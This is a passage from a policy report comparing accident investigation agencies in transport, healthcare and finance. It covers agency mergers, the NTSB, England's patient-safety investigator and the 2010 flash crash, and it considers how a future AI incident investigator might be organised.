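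Recommendations also differ between agencies. *Design, scope and focus of safety recommendations* classifies 625 of them from four aviation investigators and finds that the differences between agencies are statistically significant. Most called for moderate changes to processes and structures, and addressed local organisations. The vast majority relied on measures that employees have to interpret, such as procedures, rather than on technical barriers.

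These differences would be evidence about breadth only if someone grouped the agencies by how many sectors they cover. Even then, with only four or five agencies, other features such as legal tradition, money or staff could explain any pattern. *Human Error Views* has the same problem as the Scandinavian study, because it compares 52 air accident reports from the Dutch board with 45 from the Australian one, and both boards are multimodal. But the Dutch reports run from 1999 to 2014, and the board's remit grew beyond transport in 2005, so a researcher could compare its air reports from before and after that change.

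*Major aviation accident investigation methodologies used by ITSA members* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) draws on written answers, internal documents and sample reports from nine members of the International Transportation Safety Association, a network of independent investigators. All nine used several methods, sometimes within one investigation, but readers generally could not tell which from the published reports. This is a serious problem for any study that judges an agency's methods from its reports. The low use of systemic models in the 277 reports may partly reflect how investigators write rather than how they investigate.

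In 2026 Bills, Costello and Cattani extended the work to 12 agencies. Ten used methods based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who traced accidents up through levels of management and government, and seven used methods based on that of James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model. Five used newer systemic methods. The totals combine all the agencies, so we cannot tell whether multimodal ones choose differently. But the results show that agencies that investigate air accidents already have much the same methods available and would not need to merge to get them. Young likewise says in *The role of human factors in transport accident investigation* that the major transport investigators around the world take a systems approach.

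How investigators use a method may matter more than which method they have. Karanikas, Chionis and Plioutsias (2020), in *"Old" and "new" safety thinking*, surveyed aviation safety investigators and concluded that other factors shape their practice more than safety theories and models do.

An Australian case supports this. In November 2009 a small jet ditched in the sea near Norfolk Island. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took until August 2012 to publish its report. A television programme and then a Senate committee criticised the report, and the bureau asked the Transportation Safety Board of Canada to examine how it had handled this investigation and two others. The Canadian board's *Independent Review of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's Investigation Methodologies and Processes* (2014) found that the two multimodal agencies had similar methods, which met or exceeded the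 international standard.

In the Norfolk Island case, the bureau had applied its method badly. Nobody resolved an early misunderstanding about what the bureau and the aviation regulator were each responsible for, so the investigators collected too little information from the airline to tell whether poor flight planning was common there. Three peer reviews of the draft identified problems, many of which were never followed up. The bureau's commissioners did not review the report until 31 months after the ditching, when it was too late to recover some kinds of evidence. In the other two investigations, the teams held regular critical reviews and reached conclusions they could defend. One of these reviews led a team to gather more information about the regulator's oversight.

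So the same agency, with one remit and one method, produced both shallow and thorough work. Three investigations are a small sample, and the Canadians looked at the first because it had already attracted criticism. Still, the case suggests that an AI investigator of any breadth would do better work if someone outside the team challenged the analysis while the logs still existed and checked afterwards that the team had responded.

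### The missing study

No published study appears to have compared single-mode and multimodal agencies on the quality of their reports, the uptake of their recommendations or the accident rates in their sectors. Mauriño calls the trend towards multimodal bodies "growing and irreversible", but their popularity does not show that they work. It is plausible that broader boards investigate more deeply, though there is little evidence for or against it.

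A good test is possible, because countries broadened their boards at different times. The Swedish board handled only aviation from 1978 until 1990. Norway's did so from 1989 until it took on rail in 2002, and Denmark's from 1979 until 2004. Britain and France kept separate air investigators throughout, which supplies the control group that the Scandinavian study lacked. The researchers should look at air accident reports, since these exist from both before and after each change, whereas a new railway team has no earlier reports to compare. They could then estimate the effect of broadening as

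effect = (M₂ − M₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average depth of the air reports before and after a board broadened, and S₁ and S₂ are the averages for single-mode agencies in the same years. Suppose the average number of distinct causes per report rose from 10 to 16 at the broadened boards and from 10 to 14 at the single-mode agencies. The estimated effect of broadening would be two causes, because the other four would be attributed to reports getting longer and more detailed everywhere.

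The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That may be false, since a government that merges its investigators after a disaster may also give them more money or independence. The researchers would have to record each board's budget, staff and legal status, and leave out any merger whose effects they could not separate from those of such a reform. They should compare accidents of similar type and severity, and use coders who do not know which agency wrote each report. The coders should count distinct causes, not sentences, and judge whether the evidence supports each cause.

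To measure uptake, the study would need a recipient that receives recommendations from many agencies, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2016 EASA received 88 recommendations from investigators in 18 countries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Tallies 2016 Safety Recommendations* (2017). That is about five per country, so the researchers would need ten years or more of data. EASA has continued to publish yearly reviews, including its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2025*. The researchers would also have to grade how much change each recommendation called for, because an investigator can raise its acceptance rate by asking for very little.

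Changes inside the organisation that had the accident would be a better sign of learning. *Effects of a systems approach in occurrence investigations* (2024) looks for them at Dutch Railways, whose approach to investigation changed in 2017, by comparing five reports from before the change with four from after it. The study covers a company's own investigators and its sample is tiny, but the same design would work for national boards.

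Accident rates would probably be a useless outcome measure in aviation. Stoop and Kahan put worldwide air deaths in 2004 at about 430, so a country the size of Norway would have too few fatal accidents to show a trend. A fix to an aircraft type also protects passengers in every country that flies it, including countries in the control group. Railways would suit this part of the study better because lessons from rail accidents spread less between countries. According to a paper in the proceedings from Paul and colleagues, important lessons from a train collision in Amsterdam never took hold outside the Netherlands.

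A new AI investigator that covered several sectors could run an experiment instead of relying on historical comparisons. It could randomly assign incidents of similar severity either to teams from the affected sector alone or to teams that included an investigator from another sector. Reviewers who did not know how each team was made up could then compare the reports, and check a year later what the hospitals or banks had changed. This would not test whether one agency is better than several, because separate agencies could also lend each other staff. But if the mixed teams found nothing that the others missed, one of the main arguments for a single broad body would be much weaker.

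## What did transport agencies gain or lose by merging?

The histories of individual agencies show what governments wanted from a merger and how long it took to carry out. They cannot isolate the effect of having one agency cover several modes of transport, because most reforms changed other things too.

### Two responses to a rail crash

Britain and Taiwan both lacked an independent investigator for rail accidents when they had fatal train crashes about 20 years apart. In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended creating such an investigator. Britain already had separate branches for air and marine accidents. Rather than add rail to one of them, it set up a third, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which began work in October 2005. In October 2018 an express train derailed in Yilan in Taiwan, killing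 18 people. Taiwan had an independent investigator for aviation only. The government extended its remit to rail, shipping and roads, and it became the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board in August 2019.

Taiwan therefore had an independent rail investigator about nine months after its crash, and Britain had one after six years. Part of the gap is political, since Lord Cullen did not finish his inquiry until 2001 and Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 2003. The Taiwanese board still had to find people who knew railways, but it already had a laboratory and staff who had run investigations. A government that wanted AI incidents investigated soon would have the same reason to extend an existing board.

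In Canada, the merger replaced an aviation board that had lost its credibility. A chartered airliner crashed at Gander in December 1985, killing all 256 people aboard, and the members of the Canadian Aviation Safety Board split five to four over the cause. In 1990 the government set up the Transportation Safety Board in its place, to cover air, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. The new board had new leaders as well as a wider remit, and it took over rail and marine investigations from the bodies that regulated those industries.

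Australia merged its investigators ten years before it made them independent. The bureau formed in 1999 covered several modes of transport but stayed inside the transport department until 2009, when it became an independent agency after a review of its relationship with the aviation regulator.

### Spain merges three commissions

In August 2024, Spain passed a law to replace its separate commissions for rail, marine and air accidents with a single authority, and the government was clear about its motives. The law's preamble, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2024), describes a series of reforms that gradually made the investigators more independent, in line with European and international rules. In the decree that put the law into effect, *Real Decreto 141/2026, de 25 de febrero* (BOE, 2026), the government again stresses independence and adds that one authority doing the work of three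 bodies will bring economies of scale. The decree's preamble does not mention learning between transport modes.

At first, little changed for the investigators. They moved to the authority with the same pay and seniority, and the heads of the three old secretariats stayed on as acting directors of investigation. The ministry kept providing common services until the authority could run its own. The decree gives the authority six months to settle its list of posts, a year to approve a strategic plan and 18 months to introduce its management systems, including its investigation system. The authority started work in July 2026, according to elDiario.es' *La nueva autoridad independiente para investigar accidentes arranca en julio* (2026), so it may not have a common investigation system until January 2028. It is too early to judge whether the merger has improved anything.

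Choosing the leadership was contentious. A parliamentary committee vetoed one nominee to the governing council because of his role in the 2013 train crash at Angrois, according to Abuín's *La nueva autoridad de investigación de accidentes se constituirá* (2026). The first president had been the harbour master of A Coruña, according to Abuín's *El Gobierno aprueba el nombramiento de presidente y consejeros de la comisión* (2026).

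He immediately inherited the inquiry into a rail accident at Adamuz, in Córdoba province. In October he said the inquiry would take more than twelve months because it was "exceptionally complex", according to Europa Press' *La investigación del accidente de Adamuz (Córdoba) se extenderá* (2026). That month an investigator alleged that technical reports changed once they reached her superiors. The president denied it and said the investigators were independent, according to El Español's *Una investigadora del accidente de Adamuz denuncia cambios en informes técnicos* (2026). Nobody has shown that the merger caused the delay or that the allegation is true. But the dispute is about who inside the investigating body may alter a draft, and taking that body out of a ministry does not settle this.

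### Argentina tries to go back

Argentina set up its multimodal board, the Junta de Seguridad en el Transporte (JST), in 2019. Boletín Oficial's *Ley 27514* (2019) gave it legal personality and control of its own finances, though it remained attached to the transport ministry. Writing in the board's journal, Mauriño called the trend towards multimodal bodies irreversible. Two years later, in July 2025, Argentina's president signed a decree restricting the board to aviation.

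*Decreto 461/2025* (Boletín Oficial, 2025) gives the government's reasons. The government wanted a smaller state, and counted 111 semi-autonomous bodies with 477 senior officials between them. It argued that police forces and the coast guard already collected information at accident scenes, and that a single road accident often produced several similar reports. The decree therefore ended the board's road investigations and left shipping to the coast guard. Rail investigations went to the agency that supervises railway concessions and can penalise their operators. The government presented this as an advantage because one body would handle both investigation and enforcement.

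Argentina, however, wanted to keep a specialised, operationally independent body for aviation, because international standards apply to air accidents and independence would protect the impartiality, speed and technical quality of investigations. Impartiality, speed and quality are equally good reasons for an independent rail investigator, but in aviation Argentina also had international commitments to meet. An AI investigator would not be backed by a similar treaty, so a government looking for savings could cut it more easily.

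Congress rejected the decree in August 2025. This did not automatically revive the earlier rules, so the government had to restore them formally, according to El Cronista's *Tras el rechazo del Congreso el Gobierno dio marcha atrás* (2025). La Voz de San Justo's *Tras el rechazo legislativo el Gobierno designa directores en organismos de transporte* (2025) reports that the head of the board got his post back.

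The same decree dissolved the national highways agency and the road safety agency, which affected far more people, and a bill before the Cámara de Diputados (2025) also objected that the president could not use a decree to rewrite laws in this way. The vote was therefore not on the merits of multimodal investigation. After the reversal, the board was still not fully separate from the government department responsible for transport. JST's *Informe de Seguridad Operacional* (2025) places it under the transport secretariat, which is now part of the economy ministry.

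### Inside the NTSB

The NTSB has covered several modes of transport for nearly 60 years, so it should show what a merged agency looks like in the long run. In many ways it is still a group of specialist offices. US law requires it to have a distinct and properly staffed unit for each mode (statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*). The figures below are for fiscal year 2025 and come from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

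| Office | Full-time equivalent staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 118 | $39.7 million |
| Rail, pipelines and hazardous materials | 45 | $15.2 million |
| Highway | 33 | $11.0 million |
| Marine | 22 | $6.9 million |
| Research and engineering, for all modes | 45 | $16.4 million |
| Board members, management, legal, IT and other | 158 | $54.6 million |
| Total | 421 | $143.8 million |

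At the end of September 2025 the agency had 416 employees, down from 445 the year before, and expected to lose more. Its budget for 2026 was $145 million. For 2027 it asked for the same amount, plus $42 million to move its headquarters.

The transport modes share more in the agency's research and engineering office than anywhere else. In the year to September 2025, its materials laboratory examined parts from 141 accidents. The laboratory's recent cases include the door plug from the Alaska Airlines Boeing, a blown tyre from a coach carrying high school students, rail welds from a coal train derailment and pipes from a gas explosion. The recorder laboratory processed 529 devices, and the agency's doctors wrote more than 226 reports for all modes. After an air ambulance crashed in Nevada, engineers worked out its engine speed from the sound recorded by a surveillance camera.

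Access to shared laboratories is the best-documented gain from merging at the NTSB. A marine office with 22 people could not run laboratories like these. It could buy the tests from someone else, but it would have to wait its turn and might not know what to ask for. Sharing laboratories adds capacity, but it only sometimes helps the offices learn from each other. The same metallurgist can examine a rail weld and an aircraft fitting without either office learning anything about the other's accidents.

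### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the NTSB repeatedly. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) rated the NTSB's knowledge management as minimal, meaning it had no programme for capturing and reusing what staff knew. The NTSB's offices also chose cases differently. The highway office had a process based on the severity of the crash and the damage, while the director of the rail, pipeline and hazardous materials office relied on his own judgement.

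Good practice did not spread by itself either. Major investigations routinely took more than two years, though some offices had sped up their reports by having a project manager or deputy investigator produce them. Dillingham and Wilshusen (2008), in *National Transportation Safety Board*, told Congress that the agency, then about 40 years old, had "begun to identify and share best practices" among investigators in all modes. The agency had also done little to increase its studies of groups of accidents. It had completed only four in the six years before the 2006 audit, and officials said they lacked the staff.

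The auditors mainly criticized the agency for giving employees no good way to pass concerns up to management. After the agency introduced staff meetings and surveys, the share of employees who were positive about how managers communicated the agency's goals rose modestly, from 49% in 2004 to 57% in 2012, according to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2013). The auditors did not measure how well the offices communicated with one another, and these figures do not show whether highway investigators learned anything from colleagues in aviation.

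For many years the agency did not keep the records needed to answer that question. In 2006 it still did not track how many hours staff spent on each investigation, although the research organisation RAND had recommended doing so in 2000. By 2013 it had a system for tracking those hours but no strategy for using the data to allocate staff. In 2023 the auditors found that it kept no list of its employees' skills, according to Government Executive (2023). Without such a list, managers will struggle to identify specialists they could lend to other offices. The same article reports that the agency considers how transferable the lessons are when it decides whether to investigate, which favours cross-sector learning.

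Merging also made investigations in different modes of transport compete for staff. The law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident but gives it the most discretion over road crashes. In 2005 it investigated nearly 2,000 aviation accidents and 47 in all other modes combined. GAO warned that this left fewer people to investigate accidents in other modes that might have wider safety implications. Most of the aviation cases were limited inquiries, so the difference in effort was smaller than the difference in case numbers, but the aviation office is still larger than the other three offices combined. The highway office has 33 people, although road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, far more than aviation accidents do.

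The agency has also had to handle new technology with little growth in staff. It had about as many employees in 2023 as 20 years earlier, according to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2023). If an AI investigator had to examine every incident in hospitals but could choose its cases in banking, we would expect hospitals to take up most of its staff.

### Over-reliance on automation, from cockpits to cars

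One lesson about how people supervise a machine that usually works did carry over between transport modes at the NTSB. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot masked the growing imbalance until the aircraft rolled over. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. In its 1986 report, the NTSB listed the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

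The psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) then tested the problem in the laboratory in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the failures easily. The results suggest that the danger comes from combining automation of constant reliability with other demands on a person's attention, and that telling people to be careful may not be enough.

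The idea reached shipping in the 1990s. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, but the officers kept trusting the display. In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the company's training and the design of the system.

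In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot could steer and control speed, but a driver had to supervise it. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In September 2017 the NTSB concluded that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also concluded that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods.

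That last finding led to different recommendations. An investigator who sees only a careless driver will recommend warning drivers, but if people predictably stop watching a reliable machine, the manufacturer has to design for that. The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were built for and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was paying attention.

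In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee meant to supervise it had been looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named her distraction as the main cause but traced it to Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against "automation complacency". It recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a formal process by which a company finds and controls its own risks. Such systems were also familiar from aviation, which adopted them in 2005, according to Mauriño.

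The lesson had more effect inside the agency than on the road. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. In March 2019 another drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, much as in the Williston crash. The NTSB cited over-reliance on automation in both cases. When the board met to decide the Mountain View case in February 2020, its chairman said five of the six carmakers had answered the 2017 recommendations but Tesla had not.

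### Could a road-only agency have borrowed the idea?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for road vehicles, also examined the Williston crash and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. In April 2024, after examining hundreds of crashes, it concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, which left a gap between what they expected of the system and what it could do. The road-only agency therefore took about six and a half years longer to reach a similar view.

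But this is not a fair test of breadth, because the regulator had to decide whether the cars had a defect that would justify a recall, while the NTSB had to explain a crash. An independent investigator that covered only roads would have had the same task as the NTSB and could have read the same published research.

The NTSB may also have gained at least some of its knowledge of automation by hiring researchers, which it could have done without having an aviation office. Robert Molloy, one of the psychologists behind the 1993 experiment, went on to direct the agency's highway office.

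The merged structure probably did help in another way, because the NTSB's board members approve reports from every mode. The people who decided the Tesla and Uber cases had also read about automation in aircraft and ships, and the chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, was a former airline pilot. A highway team that wanted to blame a system's design as well as its user did not have to persuade the board that such design problems were real. A road-only agency could have borrowed the idea, but it might have done so later or with less confidence.

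### Learning without a merger

Some of the most respected investigators cover a single mode. France's BEA investigates only civil aviation, while separate bodies cover shipping and land transport. It did not need colleagues in those fields to analyse how people cope when automation disconnects and they have to take over. In June 2009 an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA's 2012 report examined how the sudden change surprised the pilots and why they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. It recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

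Air investigators also have many ways to learn from each other. Under the Annex 13 rules, the countries that designed, built, registered or operated an aircraft may each send a representative to the inquiry. The NTSB leads or supports work on more than 450 new foreign accidents and incidents a year through this arrangement. Agencies also use each other's laboratories. Ethiopia sent the recorders from a crashed Boeing 737 MAX to the BEA in March 2019, and South Korea sent the damaged flight data recorder from the Jeju Air crash to the NTSB. European air investigators train together, review each other's work and share resources through a network set up under European law.

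Most of these arrangements connect agencies within one mode of transport. A French air investigator may join an inquiry into a crash abroad but has no similar right to join a derailment inquiry in France. Separate agencies in one country have to arrange such contacts themselves. Britain's rail branch, for instance, has one of its two offices on the same site as the air branch, which makes it easier to borrow equipment or ask for advice. But the Danish board's experience suggests that sharing a site does not guarantee that people work together.

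Agencies can also learn from one another only if they publish their findings. Only about half of the air accidents investigated under international rules result in a final report, according to the head of safety at the airlines' trade association, quoted in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The head of the Flight Safety Foundation said that agencies usually blame a shortage of staff with enough expertise, though some cases are also politically sensitive. A merger could relieve part of that shortage by pooling laboratories, editors and lawyers, but it would not supply missing specialists such as jet engine experts.

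If AI investigators stayed separate, they could copy aviation's system of representatives. When a model failed in a hospital, investigators from other sectors that used it could join the inquiry, examine the evidence and check for the same fault in their own sectors. Aviation investigators can do this because a treaty specifies whom to invite and what those representatives may see. AI investigators would need similar rules, and a register of who uses which model, so that the hospital's investigator would know which sectors to invite.

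## How has investigation worked in healthcare and finance?

Transport investigators mostly study rare events that everyone can see. Hospitals harm some patients every day, often without anyone noticing at the time, and a failure at a bank may leave only wrong numbers. Many AI incidents will look more like these failures than like a plane crash. England created a standalone investigator for healthcare, but the government then spent more than a year planning to abolish it. Finance has no standing safety investigator, so regulators have had to explain its failures themselves.

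### England builds an investigator for patient safety

The English body began as an academic proposal. *Learning from failure* (Macrae and Vincent, 2014) recommended an independent centre to coordinate investigations into medical errors and system failures, drawing on practice in other high-risk industries. The National Health Service (NHS) already had many inquiries, but Macrae said in *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (Medical Xpress, 2014) that none had "the remit, capacity or authority" to routinely produce lessons for the whole system. A hospital that investigates itself cannot redesign an infusion pump that every other hospital also uses, although it can retrain its own nurses.

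Macrae took Britain's air accident branch as his model. In *The NHS needs a new approach to addressing risks*, he argued that because the branch is not a regulator, it has no stake in the system whose failures it analyses.

The government at first followed only part of this advice. After a parliamentary committee inquiry in 2015, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) started work in April 2017 under NHS Improvement, a regulator. It was meant to operate independently, but Macrae and other safety experts were already calling for a law to make it fully independent (Medical Xpress, 2017). Six years later, on 1 October 2023, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced it as a public body separate from the NHS and its regulators, though the health department still sponsors it. England had therefore moved from an embedded investigator to a standalone one covering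 the same sector, a clearer example of that change than any of the transport reforms.

The new law also created a "safe space", which prohibits HSSIB from disclosing what people tell its investigators except in limited circumstances. Macrae (2018), in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning*, had warned that without one, staff might see investigators as doing the prosecution's work and respond "legalistically, defensively, and adversarially". Opponents expected safe spaces to increase litigation, presumably because families would sue to find out what staff had said. HSSIB responds that it does not replace other inquiries. The hospital still has to investigate what happened to a particular patient, and regulators can gather their own evidence.

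Unlike a crash investigator, HSSIB usually picks a type of harm that occurs in many places, visits several hospitals and looks for causes that no single hospital could remove. Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, gave MPs an example in evidence transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026). HSSIB had examined the care of people who arrive at emergency departments in a mental health crisis, and found that the law did not help staff to look after them properly. Repeated inspections of a department could not change the law, so HSSIB addresses all its recommendations to national bodies. Benneyworth counted 39 recommendations since 2023. Three weeks later an opposition MP gave the total as 56, probably because they were counting different things.

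There is little evidence yet on whether patients are safer. HSSIB (2026) published 16 reports with 20 recommendations in the year to March 2026. It credits its work with improvements in diagnosing aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, that help more than 300 additional patients a year get treatment. This figure is a better measure than the number of reports, but it comes from HSSIB itself, and other organisations also had to act. HSSIB's chairman acknowledges in *Building a safer future for patients* (Baker, 2026) that a single organisation can rarely take credit for a change in healthcare and that better outcomes can take years to become measurable.

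### Its inquiries into software and AI

Some of HSSIB's most useful findings concern ordinary software. Under national guidance, mental health staff should not use scoring tools to predict which patients will harm themselves, yet investigators found staff using them everywhere. Benneyworth said this was because staff had to tick a risk category to get past the computer system's first screen, and because they feared a coroner would ask why they had not used such a tool. HSSIB took up both problems. An inspector checking compliance could have recorded a breach of the guidance at each hospital and missed both causes.

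Hospitals also make the same discoveries separately. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* describes an investigation of the software that hospitals use to prescribe medicines and record doses. The investigation found that lessons about the software's risks often spread through informal networks, and that responsibility for the risks fell largely to individual hospital trusts, many of which lacked the money or skills to assess them. The finding matters for AI because it shows that having one body cover a sector does not by itself spread lessons between hospitals. Healthcare already had a national investigator, a care regulator and a device regulator.

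HSSIB's review of electronic patient record systems brought together safety problems from several earlier investigations, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems*. HSSIB planned two further inquiries, one into how these systems handle referrals to specialists and one into how hospitals cope when the systems go down.

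In August 2026 HSSIB opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, which uses AI to listen to a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribe it and draft the notes. A wrong drug name in the notes could mislead every clinician who later reads them. Hospitals were adopting the tools faster than anyone was studying their safety, and the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that emerging risks would be detected, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026).

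Figures from the medical device regulator support that worry. The regulator received only five reports about these products in the twelve months to May, on problems such as wrongly captured information and failures to save files. Experts had expected more. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, they believed many providers did not know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it. An investigator that waited for reports would have had almost nothing to investigate. Because HSSIB chooses its own topics, it could start from what clinicians and national bodies were telling it. But its remit covers only healthcare. If its investigators trace a transcription error to a speech model that banks also use in their call centres, they can publish the finding but have no power to investigate what happened at the banks.

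### The plan to move it into the regulator

Less than two years after HSSIB opened, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) recommended that it stop being a separate body. HSSIB would continue as a centre of expertise, but as a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects English hospitals and care homes. Penny Dash, who had already reviewed the CQC, led the review, which covered six organisations concerned with the safety of care. The government accepted the recommendation and included it in its Health Bill in May 2026.

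The main argument for the move was that there were too many recommendations and too many channels for raising concerns. Dash found that investigations of all kinds produced many recommendations and few tangible improvements. The minister, Karin Smyth, told MPs that patients and staff faced more than 70 kinds of channel for raising concerns, and that HSSIB's isolation had weakened its effect, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) adds that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, the CQC, and that the CQC would learn from HSSIB's methods. Some of the NHS safety managers who discussed the plan in May also thought the CQC's name might give reports more weight, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The future of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* (2026).

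These arguments have some merit, since advice that nobody follows does little for patients, but they fitted HSSIB badly. HSSIB made few recommendations, whereas 30 public inquiries had produced about 1,400 by one MP's count. HSSIB also addressed none of its recommendations to hospitals, so closing it would not have reduced the number that hospital managers had to deal with.

Opponents worried most about what staff would tell investigators based at the CQC. The government promised that the CQC's other employees would not have access to evidence given to investigators, apart from statutory exceptions. Benneyworth told MPs that the bill's draft wording on "connected individuals" could let anyone at the CQC see protected material. She also thought that even if access was restricted, staff might take an investigator with a CQC email address for part of the regulator. The same bill gave the CQC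 up to five years, instead of three, to prosecute providers for unsafe care, so staff would have had to trust the restrictions while the CQC was gaining more scope to prosecute their employers.

The wall also created a legal problem. HSSIB may not hand over protected evidence without a High Court order, so if the CQC's enforcement staff needed such evidence, the CQC might have to take itself to court. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, called this "completely ridiculous" in Pulse's *Health Bill could force CQC to take itself to court*. The CQC, which stood to gain the new powers, raised the same concern in its evidence to MPs.

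The transfer also raised the question of who would investigate the CQC. HSSIB can examine any part of the health system, including its regulators, and Benneyworth said this would be very difficult for a directorate of the CQC. Ministers partly conceded the point by promising not to make the transfer until the CQC had improved. The CQC's failings were serious enough that the government ordered a review of it in 2024, and an outside investigator might need to look into failings like these.

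The plan would also have given HSSIB less control over what it investigated. The health secretary could already order an investigation but had seldom done so. According to an official impact assessment quoted by opposition MPs, the health secretary was expected to direct "the vast majority" of future investigations. If ministers had been sending HSSIB to problems already in the news, it would probably not have started with AI note-taking after five incident reports.

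The government dropped the transfer in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The health department revised its fact sheet on 22 October to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. The House of Lords was still examining the bill later that month. Because the transfer never happened, nobody knows whether staff would have stopped talking to investigators. HSIB's maternity investigators had made a similar move, to the CQC, in October 2023. But they examine individual births and share their reports with the family and the hospital, so their experience is a poor guide to what staff would tell HSSIB in confidence.

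### Sweden, Finland and Norway

Care providers in Sweden must investigate serious events themselves and report them to the health inspectorate. Sweden did not create a separate healthcare investigator, but its all-hazards board can take up a case if it chooses. In the hospital death that Wrigstad and colleagues studied, neither the board nor the hospital's own team looked for causes beyond the hospital, although the board was free to criticise health policy.

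HSSIB can look further because it sees healthcare cases all the time and can compare several hospitals before it says what is wrong. Neither advantage comes from its independence. An all-hazards board that only occasionally investigates a hospital case has to learn about wards and health budgets almost from scratch, and it has little to compare a single death with.

Finland also relies on an all-hazards board. Its Safety Investigation Authority is attached to the justice ministry, which runs neither hospitals nor railways, and it has investigated how the country handled the first phase of the Covid-19 epidemic. That inquiry had to follow decisions through health agencies, local authorities and the government. A healthcare investigator could have handled the clinical side, but the epidemic also led to school and border closures, which a board with a general remit could investigate without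 having to argue that they were health matters.

Norway already had a multimodal agency when it decided to investigate healthcare, but it still created a separate board, Ukom, which began work in 2019. Neighbouring Finland has a similar health system and made the opposite choice. Nobody appears to have compared how much the two countries learned. Benneyworth told MPs that both had investigators like hers and "excellent safety outcomes", but she gave no figures. Their results could not show which arrangement works better, because both countries are rich and have well-staffed health services, and their boards differ in breadth.

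### Two regulators explain a market crash

In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Shares in some large companies traded for a cent and others for $100,000. No investigator was already in place to explain the crash. Because it had spread between the markets for shares and futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date), staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They published preliminary findings within two weeks and a full report on 30 September.

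The investigators traced the crash to a large sale in an unsettled market. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers and the price was falling.

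The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied. In the share market, many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so sharply. Without those firms, some sell orders met only one-cent placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour.

The report's causal account is impressive. Each program did roughly what its owner designed it to do, and the report explained how the programs combined to cause harm that none of the owners intended. It took less than five months, while a major NTSB investigation can take more than a year. The regulators could also act without waiting for anyone to accept a recommendation. In June, well before the report was finished, the SEC approved rules to pause trading in a share that moved 10% in five minutes.

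Regulators ran the inquiry but still struggled to get evidence. The CFTC had detailed records of who had traded futures, but the SEC had no single record of orders across the stock exchanges and had to piece one together. In 2012 it ordered the industry to build such a record. An AI investigator would have the same difficulty with a failure that involved several companies' systems, each with its own logs and clocks.

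The futures exchange's owner publicly disputed the weight that the joint report gave to the large sale. Then, in April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the same futures market. They said he had pushed prices down by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The joint report did not mention him. Aviation rules require a country to reopen an investigation if significant new evidence appears, but here the new evidence emerged through a prosecution, whose purpose was to establish Sarao's guilt.

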